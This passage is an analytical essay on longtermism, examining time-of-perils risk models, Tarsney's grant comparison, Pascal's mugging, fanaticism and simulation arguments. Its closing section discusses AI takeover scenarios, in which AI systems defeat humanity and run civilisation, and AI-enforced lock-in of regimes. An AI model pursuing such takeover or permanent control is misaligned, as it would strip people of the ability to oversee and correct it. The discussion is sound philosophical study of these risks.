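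Rendall makes a similar point in *Extinction risk and longtermism* about the Stern Review, the British government's report on the economics of climate change. The review assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, which leaves humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this rate is at least ten times too high. At a tenth of that rate, humanity would have about a 37% chance of lasting that long. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should put the chance at about 18%, while a single rate halfway between them would give 0.4%.

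Uncertainty about the size of a constant risk also makes the estimated risk fall over time. If humanity survives ten centuries, the 20% hypothesis looks much less likely, because the chance of surviving that long under it is only 11%. In the example with even odds, the estimated risk per century drops from about 10% now to about 2% after ten centuries and about 0.01% after fifty.

This fall in danger looks just like a time of perils, but it doesn't make reducing risk more valuable. A 10% cut is worth a tenth of a century at every constant level of risk, so it is worth the same on average. If the danger really did fall along the path just described, the same cut would be worth about 56 centuries.

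The difference depends on whom the cut in risk saves. If the risk is constant, almost everyone it saves is in the dangerous world, where they will probably die out soon anyway.

The result changes if an action removes a fixed amount of risk. Suppose an asteroid programme removes a one in a million chance of extinction this century, and the uncertainty is about all the other dangers. The programme is worth five millionths of a century if the total risk is 20%, but a hundredth of a century if it is 0.01%. Nearly all of its expected value comes from the possibility that the total risk is low. Rendall is right that a lower estimate of the overall danger makes it more valuable to deal with a particular one. But if the total risk is low, there is little of it to remove, so the total gain from reducing this century's risk is still at most one century.

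### Some credence in a danger that passes

Reducing risk this century can be worth much more if risk later falls to a low level than if it stays high. As an original illustration using the time-of-perils model, suppose risk is 20% this century and one in a million in every later century, so that the safe future is worth about a million v, where v is the value of one century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, raises the chance of reaching that future by two percentage points, so the cut is worth about 20,000v. If risk instead stays at 20% in every century, the same cut is worth 0.1v.

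The table shows how much the first hypothesis adds to the expected value of the cut at different levels of credence.

| Credence that the danger passes | Value added |
|---|---|
| 1% | 200v |
| 0.1% | 20v |
| One in 10,000 | 2v |
| Five in a million | 0.1v |
| One in a million | 0.02v |

In 2019, MacAskill's lowest credence in the hinge of history hypothesis was 0.1%. The same credence in this example's hypothesis would add 20v, which is 200 times the value of the cut if the danger never ends. But credence in this example's hypothesis should be lower, because lock-in could make our century the most influential even if extinction were unlikely. A credence of 0.01% would still add 2v.

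Under the uniform prior, however, the chance that ours is the uniquely dangerous century is about one in a million if the future lasts about a million centuries. At that credence, the hypothesis adds only 0.02v. The break-even credence, at which it adds as much as constant risk does, is about five in a million. The dispute is therefore over where a reasonable credence lies between one in a million and one in a thousand.

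Someone who starts from the uniform prior needs a Bayes factor of only about five to reach the break-even point. MacAskill's estimate allowed for a factor of up to 100. A factor of 100 would raise the credence to about one in 10,000 and add 2v. Making the safe future longer doesn't change how much evidence is needed, because the prior and the break-even credence shrink together.

The credence also has to be that the danger will pass for good. Even if we are fairly confident that the present dangers will end, reducing them is worth much less if others will eventually replace them. Suppose the danger ends after this century, but a new 20% danger arises once every hundred centuries. The future after this century is then worth about 500 centuries instead of a million, and the 10% cut is worth about 10v. The break-even credence rises from five in a million to 1%.

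### Tarsney's model

Christian Tarsney builds uncertainty about later dangers into a more detailed model in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. He compares spending $1 million on public health in poor countries with spending it on existential risk. He estimates that the public health work would save about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life. The work on existential risk, such as research on new pathogens, would make civilisation slightly more likely to exist in a thousand years.

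To estimate how much the grant raises the chance of survival, Tarsney supposes that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next thousand years by at least one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else. A million dollars hires ten people for a year, which is about two trillionths of all the labour available in those thousand years. If every hour of work helps equally, the grant raises the chance by two in a hundred trillion. Tarsney considers this estimate far too pessimistic, because the first people to work on a problem usually achieve more than the last. He also chooses most of his other figures to be unfavourable to longtermism.

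The benefit lasts until something happens that would have made the grant irrelevant. One possibility is that a later catastrophe destroys the civilisation it saved. The other is that a new civilisation would have replaced ours if we had died out, perhaps because another intelligent species evolved on Earth or settlers arrived from elsewhere. If such events occur at a constant yearly rate λ, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−λt). Writing p for the increase in the chance of survival, the value of the grant is

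p × ∫ (value of civilisation in year t) × e^(−λt) dt

The integral adds up the value of every future year, giving later years less weight because the benefit is less likely to last that long.

Tarsney calculates this for two kinds of future. In one, people start settling other stars a thousand years from now and spread at a tenth of the speed of light, with an average of 300 million people around each star. The number of stars within reach grows roughly as the cube of time. In the other, people stay on Earth for up to 500 million years, and the value of civilisation each year stays the same as it is now. The table gives the value of the existential risk grant as a multiple of the value of the health grant.

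| Yearly rate (λ) | People settle other stars | People stay on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| One in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| One in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| One in a million | 47 million | 0.01 |

If people settle other stars, the existential risk grant is better when the rate is below about 0.0135% a year, or 1.3% per century. If they stay on Earth, the rate must be below about one in a million per century. Tarsney thinks this is extremely demanding, because another intelligent species might evolve more often than that. But the threshold is very sensitive to his cautious assumptions. If the grant raised the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and future life in the solar system were worth a hundred times as much as life today, the grant would be better at any rate below about 0.6% a year, or about 45% per century.

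In the first column, a tenfold fall in the rate can make the grant 10,000 times more valuable, because a civilisation that lasts ten times as long reaches about a thousand times as many stars and has ten times as long to enjoy them.

Tarsney then asks how confident anyone can be that the rate is high. He argues that we should give at least a 0.1% credence to humanity settling other stars if it survives the next thousand years, and, if it does settle them, at least a 0.1% credence to a rate of one in a million a year or less. At those minimums, the probability that both are true is one in a million. He gives the remaining credence to pessimistic assumptions, that people stay on Earth or that the rate is one in 1,000 a year. The existential risk grant is still 47 times better than the health grant, and almost all of its value comes from that one-in-a-million possibility. Without any credence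 in a low rate, it would be worth about a hundred-thousandth as much as the health grant.

So uncertainty about the danger makes an enormous difference in Tarsney's model but none in the Simple Model. This is partly because of growth, and partly because his grant raises the chance of surviving the first thousand years by the same amount whatever the rate is afterwards. That makes sense if the dangers of the next thousand years are a poor guide to later ones, as someone who believes in a time of perils would expect. Tarsney assumes constant risk only after the first thousand years, and thinks any time of perils will probably be mostly over by then.

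If the danger is instead constant over time, a rate of one in a million a year gives a total risk of 0.1% over the next thousand years, compared with 63% at a rate of one in 1,000. If the grant removed the same fraction of the risk in both cases, it would raise the chance of survival by about 1/630 as much at the lower rate. Its value would fall from 47 times that of the health grant to less than a tenth of the health grant's value. Even in Tarsney's model, a small credence that humanity has always been safe may therefore not be enough to favour the grant. The case for the grant is much stronger for someone who places that credence in a danger that people can reduce now and that later passes.

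### Which side is overconfident?

Tarsney treats his 0.1% credences as minimums and thinks anyone who went lower would be overconfident. *Extinction risk and longtermism* uses the same idea against Thorstad. Rendall quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks how people will prepare for existential risks is too uncertain for anyone to be nearly certain either that humanity will survive for a billion years or that it won't. Rendall suggests a credence of 5% or 10% that something will secure humanity's long-run survival, perhaps space settlement, a benevolent AI system with a permanent advantage over all its rivals, or a development nobody has thought of.

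A commenter asked why the figure should be 5% rather than 0.5% or 50%. Rendall replied that it was a subjective judgement, but that 0.5% seemed too low. The exact figure hardly matters in the worked example, because a 0.5% credence would still add 100v. It matters more that the 5% chance of lasting a billion years includes worlds in which humanity was never in much danger, perhaps because the technologies people fear turn out to be impossible. People in those worlds have little to prevent, and the chance of a danger that passes is therefore less than 5%. Rendall's argument needs a reasonable credence that the danger is high now, people can reduce it, and it will later become very low.

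Richard Chappell's *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025) generalises the argument. He builds on a 2010 paper in which Ord and colleagues observed that when an argument gives a disaster a tiny probability, the chance that the argument is wrong may be much larger. Chappell concludes that showing the stakes are *probably* low does little to show that they are low in expectation. Even if someone is 99% confident in a model with low stakes, a 1% credence in a model with extremely high stakes will usually determine the expected value. They could avoid this only by giving the high-stakes model negligible credence or by finding an equally credible model in which the same action does enormous harm.

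Chappell applies this to Thorstad's 2022 working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, which argued that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false. He thinks "probably false" isn't nearly enough, and he is right about the arithmetic. In the worked example, someone 99% sure that the danger will never end should still value the cut at about 200 centuries.

In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), on his blog Reflective Altruism, Thorstad replies to Chappell and argues that even a 1% credence needs evidence. The strong version of the time of perils hypothesis combines several claims: risk this century is 10% or 20%, it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and it will then stay low without exception for perhaps a million or a billion years. Thorstad doesn't think it obvious that the combination deserves a credence anywhere near 1%, or even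 one in 100,000.

He points out that people can invent any number of claims about the far future, and most of them must have tiny probabilities because they can't all be true. His example is a "time of carols", in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would give this a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. It would be pointless to respond by inventing an equally extreme happy future, and he thinks the sensible response is to ask how plausible each claim is.

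The comparison is a little unfair to the time of perils hypothesis. A future of endless carols requires very specific events that almost nobody would want, whereas many different developments could make the world safer, and most people would welcome them. But Thorstad is right that a vague credence in "things becoming safer" shouldn't go into a formula that assumes a million centuries of almost perfect safety. The earlier example of a danger that returns every hundred centuries shows how much the difference between the two matters.

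In the comments on the Reflective Altruism post, Chappell objects that people can reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, and that Thorstad can't simply treat his own prior as the default. He thinks Thorstad rules out interstellar settlement within the next two thousand years, and he finds that extremely implausible. He adds that people insure their homes against fire without expecting one.

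Whether a low credence sounds overconfident can also depend on how the question is asked. A commenter on Chappell's original post imagined one person with a 10% credence in the time of perils hypothesis and another with a credence of 10⁻²⁰. The second person sounds wildly overconfident. But if both are asked how likely humanity is to die out in the fiftieth century, if it survives that long, the second can give a modest answer such as one in 1,000. The first would expect the danger to be over by then, and seems to need a far smaller number.

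Chappell replied that the first person could also put the risk in the fiftieth century at one in 1,000 and expect it to halve in each century after that. The commenter pointed out that the risk in the hundredth century would then be about 10⁻¹⁸, which again sounds overconfident. The commenter later withdrew the objection after realising that the risk doesn't have to fall nearly so fast. If the risk in the Nth century is proportional to 1/N, the expected future can be enormous without anyone ever giving an absurdly small estimate of the risk.

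This is an important concession, but the result depends heavily on exactly how risk falls. Suppose the future can last at most a million centuries. If risk is 20% this century, half that in the next, a third of it in the one after, and so on, humanity has about a 5% chance of lasting the whole time, and a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 1,700v. If risk instead falls from one in five to one in six, then one in seven, and so on, the long-run risk in the Nth century is still roughly proportional to 1/N. But humanity then has only about a four in a million chance of lasting a million centuries, and the same cut is worth about 1.2v. Both predictions sound modest, with risk in the fiftieth century at 0.4% under the first and 1.9% under the second.

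Thorstad's other reply concerns longtermists' repeated reliance on small credences. They may say that a small credence in the time of perils is enough, and then say the same about a large future population, or about the claim that morality requires people to maximise expected value. Each answer may be acceptable by itself, but each removes some zeroes from the estimate. Thorstad calls his strategy "shedding zeroes", and hopes that many moderate doubts will together undermine the longtermist argument, even though no single objection can.

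In the worked example, the cut is worth 200,000 times as much if the danger passes as if it never ends. A 0.1% credence that the danger passes reduces this advantage to a factor of 200. If other doubts reduce it by another factor of 100, the possibility that the danger passes adds only 0.2v to the cut's expected value. Tarsney's estimates are larger, so doubts can reduce them further before the advantage disappears. If he also gives a one in a million credence to future people building computers around the stars, with each star supporting the equivalent of 10²⁵ happy lives, his existential risk grant becomes about 160 billion times as valuable as the health grant. But nearly all of that value comes from a combination of assumptions with a joint credence of about one in a trillion.

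## Multiplying a tiny chance by a vast future

An anonymous commenter on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* objected that Ord's prior, which favours early times, makes a pivotal present likely only if the future is short. Ord replied that he used to share this intuition, but that the mathematics gives the opposite result, because a vast future's size can make up for its improbability.

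### A prior that favours early times

Ord starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event that hasn't happened yet. If n periods have passed without the event, and we began with no idea how likely it was in each, the rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that it happens in the next period. Human beings have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If nothing in that time has settled the long-run future, the chance that something will do so this century is about one in 2,000.

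Ord thinks it makes more sense to count lives than years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the chance to about 5%. He slightly prefers a variant of the rule that halves both figures.

MacAskill objected that the rule gives strange answers to similar questions. The first person who ever lived would have to be 50% confident of being the strongest person in history, even if they knew that billions would follow. If only three people ever lived, their chances of being the most influential would add up to 75% instead of 100%. Ord replied that he would use the rule for events such as extinction, which can't happen later if they happen early, but not for strength.

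A more serious problem is that the rule predicts the event has already happened. If we count in centuries, it gives only a one in 2,001 chance that the event would not have happened by now. MacAskill argued that so many centuries without such an event should move us towards priors on which these events are very rare, and Ord accepted that this might weaken or even eliminate his argument.

The fact that nothing decisive has happened yet is weaker evidence against Ord's prior if we count lives. Suppose someone initially gives equal credence to Ord's prior and to one on which a decisive event is extremely unlikely at any time. Counting lives, Ord's prior gives just under a 5% chance that nothing decisive would have happened by now, so their credence in it should fall to just under 5%. Ord's prior also gives just under a 5% chance of a decisive event this century. Multiplying the two gives about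 a 0.2% chance of a decisive event this century, which is still about two thousand times MacAskill's original one in a million.

### An infinite expected population

None of this shows that a pivotal present and a vast future are likely *together*, which was the commenter's point. Ord's answer uses a prior from the physicist Richard Gott, who assumes that we have a 10% chance of being in the first 10% of all the people who will ever live, a 1% chance of being in the first 1%, and so on. About 100 billion people have lived so far. For the total to exceed a trillion, we would have to be in the first tenth, so the chance of that is 10%. In general,

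P(more than n people ever live) = 100 billion / n

There is a 50% chance that no more people will live after us than have lived already. But the future population could be very large, and the table shows how much each range of population sizes adds to the expected total.

| Total number of people | Chance | Average size in this range | Added to the expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion to 1 trillion | 90% | 256 billion | 230 billion |
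| 1 trillion to 10 trillion | 9% | 2.56 trillion | 230 billion |
| 10 trillion to 100 trillion | 0.9% | 25.6 trillion | 230 billion |

Each range is a tenth as likely as the one before it but ten times as large, so it adds the same amount to the expected total. The ranges never end, so the total is infinite. Ord stressed that no single enormous future is responsible for this.

The commenter recognised a version of the St Petersburg paradox, an eighteenth-century puzzle about a game with a 1/2 chance of paying $2, a 1/4 chance of paying $4, a 1/8 chance of paying $8, and so on. Every possible prize adds one dollar to the game's expected value, so the game seems to be worth more than any finite price. But this result depends on prizes that keep doubling without limit. If the casino can pay no more than about a trillion dollars, the game is worth only about $41. The commenter pointed out that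 the value also becomes finite if the prizes grow slightly more slowly. If they grow by a factor of 1.99 instead of 2, the game is worth $199.

Gott's prior is just as fragile. If no more than a trillion trillion people can ever live, the number in MacAskill's example of settling a small part of the galaxy, the expected total is only about 3 trillion. This is because there are 13 tenfold steps between 100 billion and a trillion trillion, and each adds 230 billion people to the expected total. Ord acknowledged that a limit of 10¹⁰⁰ people would also keep the expected population fairly modest. It would be about 20 trillion. Even without a limit, the expected total would be just 1.1 trillion if the chance of exceeding n people fell in proportion to 1/n¹·¹ instead of 1/n.

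Three trillion people is still about thirty times as many as have ever lived, and at ten billion births per century they would take nearly 300 centuries to be born. But a future of that size isn't large enough to make preventing extinction matter more than everything else.

Reducing the risk this century might not be very valuable even if the expected population is infinite. As Ord noted, Gott's prior is what we get if the risk is constant but we don't know how high it is. Removing all of this century's risk is then worth only one century, even though the average future is infinitely long. The infinite total comes from worlds where the risk is almost zero, and people in those worlds have almost nothing to prevent. Ord's argument also requires the danger to pass if reducing risk now is to be worth far more than a century.

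Ord said that the calculation didn't quite answer the commenter's claim about influence, and that he didn't think work on existential risk needed saving from this challenge anyway.

### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a prior that rules out this kind of argument. He was responding to *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky 2007), in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill an unimaginable number of people. With so many lives at stake, even a tiny chance that the stranger is telling the truth seems to justify paying.

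Yudkowsky designed the story to expose a problem with a common way of setting priors, in which hypotheses that take more information to describe get lower probabilities. A very short description can specify a very large number, so as hypotheses become more complicated, their payoffs can grow much faster than their probabilities shrink. The sum that gives an action's expected value over all the hypotheses then does not converge.

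*Pascal’s Muggle* (Yudkowsky 2013) explains Hanson's solution and calls it a leverage penalty. If the fate of S people depends on one person, only about one in S people can be in that person's position. Someone who knows nothing about their own position should therefore start with a chance of about 1/S of having such power. The chance multiplied by the stake is then

1/S × S = 1

however large S is. This resembles the cancellation under the uniform prior, but here S is the number of people someone *could* affect, whether or not those people ever live.

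That difference matters for Kiely's objection that a civilisation that dies out can still have had a vast future at stake. In the earlier example of a preventable 10% danger with a million centuries to follow, the stake measured by potential size was about 100,000 centuries. Under the leverage penalty, the chance that a single century decides the fate of a million others is at most about one in a million, so the expected stake falls back to about one century.

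Hanson's reasoning doesn't quite justify this use of the penalty, because it depends on how many people actually exist. Suppose a thousand planets each have 100 billion inhabitants, who could fill their galaxy with a trillion trillion descendants. If one planet succeeds, only about one in ten billion of all the people who ever live had this power. But if every planet fails, everyone who ever lived had it. Applying the penalty to the potential size of the future therefore also requires assuming that some of the civilisations with this power survive.

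Evidence can overcome the penalty. Suppose the stranger tears open the sky, and this sight is a billion times more likely if the story is true than if it is false. The chance that the stranger can save S people rises from 1/S to about a billion divided by S, so paying the five dollars would now save about a billion lives in expectation. Oddly, this figure is the same whatever number the stranger named, provided that the number was large enough for the story to remain improbable.

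The same applies to the hinge of history. If the evidence that we live at the hinge has a Bayes factor of 100, the highest MacAskill would accept, the expected stake rises from about one century to about 100 centuries, however long the future could last.

Yudkowsky gives two reasons for accepting the leverage penalty. One is Hanson's observation that very few people can have enormous power over others. The other is that expected values would otherwise not converge, and he knows of no better way to make them converge. But the penalty isn't enough alone, because if every possible value of S adds the same amount, the total is again infinite, as it is with Gott's prior. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the older penalty for complicated hypotheses.

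Without the second penalty, people could also haggle with the stranger. If the chance of saving S people is 1/S, then five dollars buys one life on average. The stranger might then agree to save S/500 people for a penny. The chance of that would be 500 times higher, so the penny would also buy one life on average, at 1/500 of the price.

### Evidence nobody could ever have

Yudkowsky's main objection is that the penalty may require an impossible amount of evidence. He imagines the stranger offering to save a googolplex of people. A googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros, and a googolplex is 1 followed by a googol zeros. Raising a chance of one in a googolplex to even odds would take more than a googol bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds. If a person's senses deliver a million bits a second, a century of experience provides only about 3 × 10¹⁵ bits, so the person would have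 to go on disbelieving the stranger whatever happened in the sky.

The same refusal would extend to science. In another of Yudkowsky's stories, a physicist finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the observations. A colleague notices that if the equations are true, our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex of people. People today would then have power over a googolplex of lives, so the colleague concludes that the equations must be wrong. Ord similarly objects that the uniform prior proves too much.

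These examples use numbers far larger than anyone expects the human population to reach. Yudkowsky roughly estimates that the reachable universe could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. About 100 billion people have lived on Earth so far, and he puts the prior chance of being among the people who determine such a future at around 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes only about 226 bits of evidence.

He thinks we already have this evidence, because hardly anyone in such a future would have experiences like ours. Only people on the early Earth would see a civilisation that hasn't yet left its own planet. Most of the improbability lies in being one of these people, and we can see that we are. Being one of the few who work on existential risk adds much less.

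MacAskill's one in a million trillion looks less forbidding on this view. It corresponds to about 60 bits, and knowing that we are early removes most of them. In a future of a trillion trillion people, only one in ten trillion will be among the first 100 billion. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the million most influential people all belong to this early group. A member then has at least a one in ten million chance of being one of them, 100 billion times the original figure.

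In the comments on the 2019 post, MacAskill agreed that earlier generations deserve more weight, and thought it made little difference whether we call this part of the prior or evidence. The disagreement is about how much being early matters. Early people can shape everything that comes later, but they know less about what they are doing than later people will.

Yudkowsky also warns against accepting a tiny prior without question and then finding clever reasons to doubt all the evidence against it. Someone who does this can never change their mind. MacAskill is open to this criticism when he argues that the most likely reason we seem to live at the hinge of history is faulty reasoning. But people have often been wrong about the importance of their own time, so evidence about it is less reliable than evidence about which planet they live on, which nobody is likely to get wrong.

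Even Yudkowsky isn't satisfied with the penalty. He finds it strange to hand over five dollars while insisting that the chance of its doing any good is almost zero. If he saw the sky open, he would conclude that his prior had been wrong and think again, instead of just multiplying it by the new evidence. Strong evidence for something with a prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ suggests a mistake in the prior, the evidence, or both.

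### Are we simulated?

We may only *seem* to live at a decisive time. Our descendants might run detailed simulations of the past, and MacAskill argues in the 2019 post that they would probably be most interested in the most important periods, just as historians today study the Industrial Revolution far more than fourth-century Indonesia. If so, someone who seems to live at the hinge of history would be unusually likely to be in a simulation.

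If we live in a simulation, there would be much less reason to work on extinction risk. The simulated world would probably have a short future, and prolonging it might achieve nothing, because its creators could run another simulation afterwards. MacAskill is reluctant to put much weight on this. He prefers the more ordinary explanation that some of the arguments that we live at the hinge of history aren't very strong.

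Carl Shulman replied in the comments that the number of simulations matters less than what the people in them can do. In his example, people at the real hinge of history influence 10⁶⁰ future people, and simulators copy their lives 10⁵⁰ times. People at a less important time influence 10⁵⁵ future people, and simulators copy their lives 10⁴² times. The copies can't affect anything beyond their own lives. The table applies his figures to one person at each time.

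| | Hinge of history | Less important time |
|---|---|---|
| People influenced by the real person | 10⁶⁰ | 10⁵⁵ |
| Simulated copies of that person | 10⁵⁰ | 10⁴² |
| Average influence per copy | 10¹⁰ | 10¹³ |

By headcount, anyone who seems to be at the hinge is almost certainly simulated, and the average influence of such people is a thousand times lower than the average at the less important time. But the real person and the copies think alike, so they will make the same choice. Shulman argues that we should judge that choice by everything it affects. At the hinge, it affects 10⁶⁰ lives through the real person and only 10⁵⁰ through the copies, so the copies account for about one ten-billionth of the total.

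Shulman grants that the answer would change if simulations contained most of the value in history. In his example, that would take more than 10⁶⁰ copies.

His conclusion doesn't depend on treating all the copies as making one choice. Someone who considers only their own choice has a one in 10⁵⁰ chance of being the real person, but multiplying this by 10⁶⁰ still gives an expected influence over ten billion people. For that person, though, almost all the value of acting comes from a tiny chance that it matters at all.

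### Should tiny chances guide what people do?

*Fanaticism* is philosophers' name for the view that a tiny chance of something good enough is always better than a modest good for certain. Bostrom's 2009 version of Pascal's mugging shows where this view can lead. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon offers Blaise Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. If Pascal thinks the chance that the offer is genuine is at least one in a quadrillion, his expected gain is at least a thousand happy days, so he hands over the wallet.

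Russell (2022) continues the story in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, where Pascal's friend Arnauld advises him to allow for the possibility that he has miscalculated his expected utilities. The two consider how far this could help him plan to avoid future muggings. The philosophers Hiller and Hasan suggest instead that Pascal might also receive some fantastic reward for *keeping* his wallet, from a source he hasn't thought of. If there are many such possibilities, they argue, he can discount the one the mugger happened to mention.

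Yudkowsky had already rejected a simpler version of this reply, in which the chance that paying saves a vast number of people exactly balances the chance that it kills them. He argued that the two chances would never be exactly equal, and that with stakes this large, even the slightest difference would determine whether to pay. Hiller and Hasan's reply also seems less useful against the argument for reducing existential risk. Research on pandemics could backfire, but we have specific reasons to think it is more likely to prevent extinction than cause it.

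Fanaticism is hard to reject altogether. Hayden Wilkinson argues for it in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), partly through a series of small steps. Suppose we can save a thousand lives for certain. A 99% chance of saving ten thousand seems better, and a 98% chance of saving a hundred thousand seems better still. If we keep lowering the chance by a hundredth of its value and making the payoff ten times larger, the chance reaches one in a million trillion after a little over 4,100 steps.

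If each step is an improvement, the final gamble must be better than saving a thousand people for certain. To avoid this conclusion, we have to say either that at some point no increase in the payoff, however large, could make up for a slightly smaller chance, or that a series of improvements can leave us with something worse.

Other philosophers would treat very small probabilities as zero. In the eighteenth century, the Comte de Buffon proposed ignoring anything less likely than one in 10,000. Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), puts his threshold at about one in two quadrillion. Any threshold causes trouble when people take the same small risk many times. A one in three quadrillion chance of disaster falls below Monton's threshold, but someone who took that risk three quadrillion times would have about a 63% chance of causing it.

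Where the threshold lies matters a great deal. In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Gregory Lewis points out that people routinely insure against or try to prevent one-in-a-million risks. He thinks it is reasonable to worry about Pascal's mugging when someone appeals to a 10⁻²⁰ chance of an astronomical payoff, but not when the risk is one in a million or higher.

By that standard, the 0.1% at the bottom of MacAskill's 2019 range isn't tiny, because it is higher than even Buffon's threshold. MacAskill wrote in the 2019 post that a 0.1% chance of living at the hinge could plausibly be enough to make the far future our main concern. People would normally also take seriously a probability of about five in a million, the break-even credence in the earlier example. But one in a million trillion does count as tiny, because it is about 500 times lower than Monton's very permissive threshold.

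But the chance that humanity is in danger differs from the chance that a particular action will save it. A mugger could warn of a catastrophe that is 50% likely and offer to prevent it with magic. Paying the mugger would still be a gamble on a minute chance. Similarly, Tarsney's cautious estimate was that a million-dollar grant would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by two in a hundred trillion. If the grant helps to secure a vast future only in a scenario with a 0.1% chance of being true, its chance of securing that future is about two in a hundred quadrillion. That is below Monton's threshold, even though 0.1% is far above it.

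Petra Kosonen argues in *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* (2023) that ignoring tiny probabilities doesn't defeat longtermism. The chance that one person's contribution makes the difference may be negligible, but many people acting together can have a substantial effect. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Pascal's mugging* compares work on these risks to voting, which people don't usually regard as a mugging even though one vote very rarely decides an election.

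It therefore makes sense to consider the whole effort instead of one donor's share. Suppose a large public programme would cut this century's risk of extinction from 20% to 18%, and that humanity, if it survives, has a 0.1% chance of a vast, safe future. The programme then has a one in 50,000 chance of securing that future. That chance is small, but governments already spend money to prevent less likely disasters. If the 0.1% were instead one in a million trillion, the programme's chance would be one in 50 million trillion, and only someone who accepts fanaticism could justify the programme by the size of the future.

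## What this implies for reducing AI risk now

In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years at about one in ten, higher than all other risks combined. Thorstad models any such catastrophe as extinction, with nothing of value afterwards. This assumption fits AI less well than it fits an asteroid, because an AI that defeated humanity would still exist afterwards.

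### Would an AI catastrophe shorten the future?

MacAskill and Assadi (2026) point out in *Beyond Existential Risk* that an AI takeover could kill everyone without ending the civilisation that humans started. AI systems might go on running it for billions of years. They might instead keep some humans alive, as people have done with giant pandas, in a future that is still worth almost nothing.

The chance that our time is pivotal depends heavily on whether an AI catastrophe would leave behind AI systems that last a long time. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and civilisation otherwise lasts a million centuries. If the catastrophe would end everything, the prior chance that ours is the most influential century left is at least 10%, by Kiely's argument. If AI systems would take over and also last a million centuries, the future is long either way, and the prior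 is one in a million. If one AI catastrophe in ten would leave nothing behind, the prior is about 1%.

Someone who accepts the uniform prior can't start by assuming a 10% chance of a permanent takeover. Nobody could change anything after such a takeover, so ours would be the last century that matters. A 10% chance of takeover, unlike a 10% chance of extinction, would therefore mean a 10% chance that ours is the decisive century out of a million. Reaching 10% from the uniform prior takes a Bayes factor of about 110,000, and MacAskill estimated a factor of at most 100 in 2019.

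The answer also depends on who counts as a person. If the AI systems that replaced us had no experiences, nobody would live in those million centuries, so the future would count as short if a takeover killed everyone. The chance that we are pivotal would then depend on whether machines can be conscious. This dependence is strange, and perhaps a reason to trust the uniform prior less.

If a future run by AI systems is worthless, an AI takeover would lose as much value as extinction. A takeover can therefore count as an ending when we calculate the value at stake, even though it doesn't count as one when we calculate the prior.

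Other lock-ins would leave a future that is merely worse than it could have been. To compare these with extinction, MacAskill and Assadi split the value of an action into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we avoid one. Writing 0 for what happens by default and 1 for what happens with the action, the gain is

(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀)

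The part before the plus sign comes from making survival more likely, and the part after it comes from making the surviving future better. In their example, small terrorist groups can build weapons that would kill everyone, which creates a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would lock in authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable. If K₀ is 1, the government adds 0.01 by making survival more likely and subtracts 0.05 by making the future worse, so it does more harm than good.

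The length of the future doesn't affect this choice, because it multiplies both parts equally. But it matters a lot whether the government also makes later centuries safer. If the risk is 1% in every century, the expected future is 99 centuries. A government that permanently halved the risk would raise that to 199 centuries, each worth 95% as much, which is equivalent to about 189 centuries at full value.

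MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. It could happen through space settlement. Star systems are so far apart that whoever holds one could probably defend it against a much richer attacker, so the first division of space might last indefinitely. The effects of earlier events could also become permanent in stages. A dictator might secure power for ten years, use that time to find a way to hold on for another twenty, and within those twenty years get an AI system able to enforce the regime forever. *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay from Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill works, gives the example that which country comes to dominate this century could have permanent effects.

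Forethought's *Better Futures* argues that there is more to gain by improving the future than by making survival more likely. If so, safety is only part of what AI policy can achieve. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, but the future if it survives would be only a tenth as good as it could be. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best possible. Removing all the risk would raise this to 10%, while making the future twice as good would raise it to 16%.

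The view that nothing except extinction has lasting effects would be a reason to reject all this, but MacAskill and Assadi note that it also undermines most work on AI alignment, meaning efforts to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. If only the survival of civilisation matters, and civilisation survives an AI takeover, then a takeover is no emergency. The usual concern about AI already assumes that people alive now can affect the *character* of a very long future.

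A commenter on the forum summary of *Against Maxipok* suspected that most lasting departures from the best outcomes would leave the future less than a tenth as good. Those departures would then count as existential catastrophes, and reducing existential risk would remain the right aim. This is a fair objection to the paper's main conclusion, but it doesn't restore the high prior, because a future that is a tenth as good can be just as long.

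### AI as the end of the danger

*High risk, low reward* does not examine one way the time of perils could end. In a footnote, Thorstad mentions the argument that AI could put civilisation under the control of a single entity capable of managing existential risks. He says only that answering it would raise questions about AI that are hard to address in one paper.

The argument matters because AI might end the danger quickly. Wisdom, wealth and space settlement might each take many centuries to do so, and humanity probably wouldn't last that long at a 20% risk per century. If AI ended the danger this century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, would be worth 20 centuries if the later risk were 0.1% per century, and 200 centuries if it were 0.01%.

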